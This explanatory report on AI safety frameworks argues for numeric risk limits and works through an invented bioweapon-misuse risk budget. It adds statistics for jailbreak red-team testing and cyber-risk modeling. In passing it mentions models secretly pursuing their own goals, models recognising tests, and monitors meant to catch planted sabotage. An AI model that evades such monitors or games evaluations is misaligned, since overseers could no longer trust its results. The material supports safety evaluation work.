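Anthropic's second reason is that the science of evaluation is immature. The company dropped its sixfold safety margin partly because it couldn't confidently predict how large the margin needed to be. This is a strange reason to have no fixed margin, since uncertainty normally calls for a larger one. Anthropic could reply that too wide a margin would require expensive safeguards for harmless models.

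Anthropic also says it can't yet specify in detail which safeguards future models will need. But Koessler and colleagues point out that a risk limit can stay in force while the safeguards change. Anthropic made its safeguard requirements more "outcome-focused" in 2024, and a required outcome can include a number.

The companies' argument is stronger for misalignment than for misuse. Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals, so a precise limit might rely on a score that measures the wrong thing, as xAI's honesty score arguably did. For misuse, testers can at least count how often attackers get past the safeguards.

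### Why critics want precision

A vague standard is hard to fail. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that predictions using words like "significantly" are much harder to prove wrong than numerical ones. A company that predicts its model won't significantly increase cybercrime can still say it was right if losses then rise by 30 percent. But if it predicts a tenfold rise and there is none, its risk model clearly needs work.

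A numerical criterion can also be easy to meet if the company controls the estimate. One remedy Koessler and colleagues suggest is to have different people estimate each step of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen, producing more of it and releasing it, so that none of them controls the overall estimate.

Critics also worry that a company will reinterpret a vague standard when a valuable launch depends on it. A company can still change a precise standard, as Anthropic did before releasing Claude Opus 4, but the change is easier to see. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had weakened over time without a clear justification, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or just lowered its standards.

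Anterola and colleagues argue that when companies' thresholds can't be compared, one company can move faster while claiming to be as safe as its rivals, which gives those rivals a reason to speed up too. They propose common minimum thresholds that any company could exceed.

The remaining complaint is that outsiders can't check a vague standard. METR could criticize Anthropic's evidence for a "very low" rating, but it couldn't say whether the risk was higher than Anthropic allows, because Anthropic hasn't stated a maximum.

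### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues proposed a way to connect the two in 2024. A company or regulator first limits the probability and severity of harm, for example by requiring that a model not raise the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people by more than 1 in 100,000. They must also specify which harms count, where, over what period, and how directly the model must cause them.

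The company then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to the harm and estimates how likely each one is. It uses this to set the capability threshold at the level of ability where an AI model without safeguards would exceed the limit. It can also work out how much its safeguards must reduce the risk of a model that crosses the threshold. Ziosi and colleagues note that without a link to a specific harm, it is harder to justify a safeguard or decide how strong it should be.

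Somebody still has to choose the limit, and copying another industry doesn't settle what it should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The choice depends on how much people value the benefits of AI, what safeguards cost, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate decision-makers.

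### A worked risk budget

Engineers can use a limit to work out how good a safeguard has to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company allows its model to cause an average of one death per year through biological attacks that would otherwise have failed. It makes three estimates:

- 50 people a year will try to use the model for an attack.
- Anyone who defeats the safeguards has a 1 in 500 chance of carrying out an attack that would otherwise have failed.
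- Each successful attack will kill 10,000 people on average.

Without safeguards, the model would cause 50 × 1/500 × 10,000 = 1,000 deaths per year on average. Reducing this to one death per year requires safeguards that fail against at most 1 in 1,000 attackers.

This is a rate per attacker, and each attacker can try many times. If each made 200 independent attempts, the safeguards would meet this rate only if they failed on no more than about 1 in 200,000 attempts. A company that reports a failure rate therefore has to explain what it counts as one test.

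The verdict also depends heavily on the estimates. The table shows the effect of a tenfold error in the company's estimate of the number of attackers.

| Attackers per year | Highest acceptable failure rate | Safeguards that fail against 1 in 2,000 attackers | Safeguards that fail against 1 in 200 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 100 | Pass | Pass |
| 50 | 1 in 1,000 | Pass | Fail |
| 500 | 1 in 10,000 | Fail | Fail |

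A tenfold error in the chance of success or the number of deaths would have the same effect, because the calculation multiplies all three estimates.

A limit on average deaths also treats one death every year the same as an attack that kills 10,000 people once every 10,000 years. A company mainly worried about catastrophes would need a separate limit on the probability of a very large attack.

### What a perfect test score proves

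Suppose the company tests its safeguards against *n* independent attackers and none succeeds. The true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. The chance that all *n* attackers fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the company can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate for which that chance is below 5 percent.

The highest rate that can't be ruled out is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

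After 300 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. To show that its safeguards fail against no more than 1 in 1,000 attackers, the company would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. If the safeguards failed in one of those tests, the upper bound would rise to about 1 in 630, and the company would need roughly 1,700 more tests without another failure to bring it back down to 1 in 1,000.

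Each of these tests represents everything one attacker might try, which could take weeks, so running thousands of them would be impractical. Trying small variations on the same jailbreak 3,000 times wouldn't be a substitute, because the results wouldn't be independent.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, four outside companies looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. If each company counts as one independent test, this result rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only the possibility that more than about 53 percent of similarly skilled teams would succeed. (This figure comes from the exact formula because the 3/*n* shortcut doesn't work for so few tests.) The teams' many individual attacks provide further evidence, but they can't show that only 1 in 1,000 such teams would succeed.

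The same problem affects capability tests. Anterola and colleagues base part of their proposal on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 3 to 56 percent. Several earlier models never completed it, and Anterola and colleagues list their success rates as below 5 percent. But a model that fails 10 times out of 10 could have a true success rate as high as 26 percent.

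### How good are the estimates?

The most detailed attempt to estimate AI risk so far covers cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, how many attempts each would make, the chance of success and the damage. They did this first for attackers with little or no AI, then for attackers using AI at different levels of ability. They combined the estimates in a simulation that repeatedly drew random values from the range given for each input. In seven of the nine cases, the AI available in late 2025 increased the expected damage.

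Nine human experts made estimates for only one of these cases, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Language models simulating experts made the estimates for the others. When both groups assessed the ransomware case, the humans' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times higher than the models'. An error of that size was enough to reverse the result in the risk budget.

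The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI's tasks got harder, so the estimates are least reliable for the most capable models. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions yet. They published the numbers so that experts could see exactly where they disagree, which is difficult when one says "low" and another says "moderate".

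Anterola and colleagues worked back from a harm limit to a requirement for safeguards. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and modeled how much damage an AI as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add. They calculated that to keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to reduce the risk to about 1.5 percent of what it would be if anyone could use the AI through a public interface.

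The $500 billion estimate has a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The added damage rises in proportion to this estimate, so the requirement could range from about 7 percent to 0.7 percent. Anterola and colleagues also chose many of the other inputs themselves and call the result illustrative.

A company could still use a rough estimate to reject the clearly dangerous options, and look for better evidence about the rest. Even at the bottom of the range, public access would add about $13 billion in damage, far above the $1 billion limit. So if the other inputs are roughly right, the model shouldn't be available to everyone without stronger protection. It's less clear whether giving it to a vetted group would be safe, because the answer changes with the assumptions.

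For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a number. For automated AI research, they proposed measuring whether a model speeds up AI progress beyond its past trend, rather than estimating harm. Criteria can therefore be made precise more easily for some threats than for others, and a framework doesn't need the same kind of criterion for each.

### Safety margins and combined limits

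A safety margin makes a company act before its best estimate of the risk reaches the limit. The EU Code of Practice requires one, but Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks often don't include one.

For capability tests, the margin should reflect how much better the model might do if testers put more effort into drawing out its abilities. OpenAI's framework treats a test result as the least a model can do. The blog ailabwatch objects that testing is meant to find the most it can do, and suggests adding a conservative margin for better testing methods.

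In the simulated network attack, models performed up to 59 percent better when testers gave them ten times as much computing, and the gains showed no sign of leveling off. A company that tests with the smaller budget would therefore need a wide margin.

For risk estimates, the company could use a cautious figure instead of its best guess. In the risk budget, planning for 500 attackers instead of 50 would mean that safeguards could fail against only 1 in 10,000 attackers. But if the company also made the other two estimates ten times more cautious, the requirement would become 1 in a million, which almost no safeguard could meet. A better method would be to simulate the whole calculation and require, say, a 95 percent chance that the total is below the limit.

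Separate limits for each threat can also add up to more risk than anyone intended. If a company allows a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe from each of four independent threats, it allows a total yearly chance of about 4 in 10,000. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI companies often don't state the criteria for overall risk.

For rocket launches, the US space industry used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic releases and blast pressure. According to Koessler and colleagues, it replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which lets an operator accept more of one danger if it reduces another.

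This would be harder for AI, because the harms have different units. A company can add up deaths from biological attacks and cyberattacks, but it's unclear how to add the damage that manipulation does to public trust. The company would also have to decide whether one unacceptable risk should block a model even when the total risk is low. A company could start with a combined limit on deaths and keep separate standards for everything else.

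### Fixing the test in advance

A company that chooses its passing score after seeing the results can always pass. Repeating a test and reporting only the best result can have a similar effect. For example, if noisy results give a set of safeguards a 50 percent chance of passing each time, a company that runs the test four times has a 94 percent chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.5⁴).

Anterola and colleagues would therefore have testers set the number of attempts, the computing budget and the software setup beforehand. A model would cross their lowest cyber threshold when the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate was above zero. They chose this rule to keep one noisy result from deciding the outcome, but with their statistical method a single success is enough to raise the lower end above zero. They could fix this by requiring the lower end to be above a small positive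 rate, such as 2 percent.

Criteria fixed in advance can't cover every surprise. For example, testers might discover halfway through that the model recognizes the test, which would make a passing score meaningless. The company can allow for this by treating the criteria as a minimum. It would have to hold back a model that failed them, but could also hold back a model that passed if a problem came up that it hadn't anticipated.

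### Precision without a full risk estimate

A company can make its decisions easier to check even if it can't estimate the total risk. The simplest step is to publish the result that each safeguard must achieve. For jailbreaks, the measure could be the cost of finding one. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which includes a minimum standard for safeguards from the research group FAR.AI, estimates this cost for universal jailbreaks of different models. If the testers don't find one, it gives a statistical lower bound.

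For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could have replaced "considerable time and effort" with a minimum cost to attackers, such as $1 million, and had outsiders test whether it was met. This wouldn't have shown how many attackers could afford to spend that much, but it would have given OpenAI a standard it could fail to meet.

A company can also say what evidence would make it reverse a decision. For example, it might promise to restrict a model's biology answers within 24 hours of anyone publishing a jailbreak that works on more than half of the company's test questions. Companies that follow the EU Code already have to give regulators a list of such conditions, and they could publish much of it without helping attackers.

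Simulations could help companies choose the deadline for responding to a jailbreak. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models what happens when someone releases a jailbreak while other users are partway through a misuse attempt. It assumes that the release doesn't change how often people attempt misuse. The publicity might attract more attackers, so a company should probably set a shorter deadline than the one it gets from the simulation.

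A company that pauses development can write down what has to happen before the pause ends. When Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, it could have set two conditions for starting. An outside team would have to spend four weeks trying to steal a model's weights and fail, and Anthropic's monitors would have to catch at least 95 of 100 planted acts of sabotage. The pause would continue automatically if the company failed either test. Passing both wouldn't prove that the training was safe, but it would show that the decision to end the pause was based on the risks that prompted it.

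Companies can also use a risk limit without basing the final decision on it alone. Koessler and colleagues suggest that exceeding a limit could oblige a company to run more tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. The company could require board approval for any estimate above 1 in 100,000, and a regulator's approval for any estimate above the limit. An estimate that is too high might then send a safe model for extra review, but it wouldn't automatically block the release.
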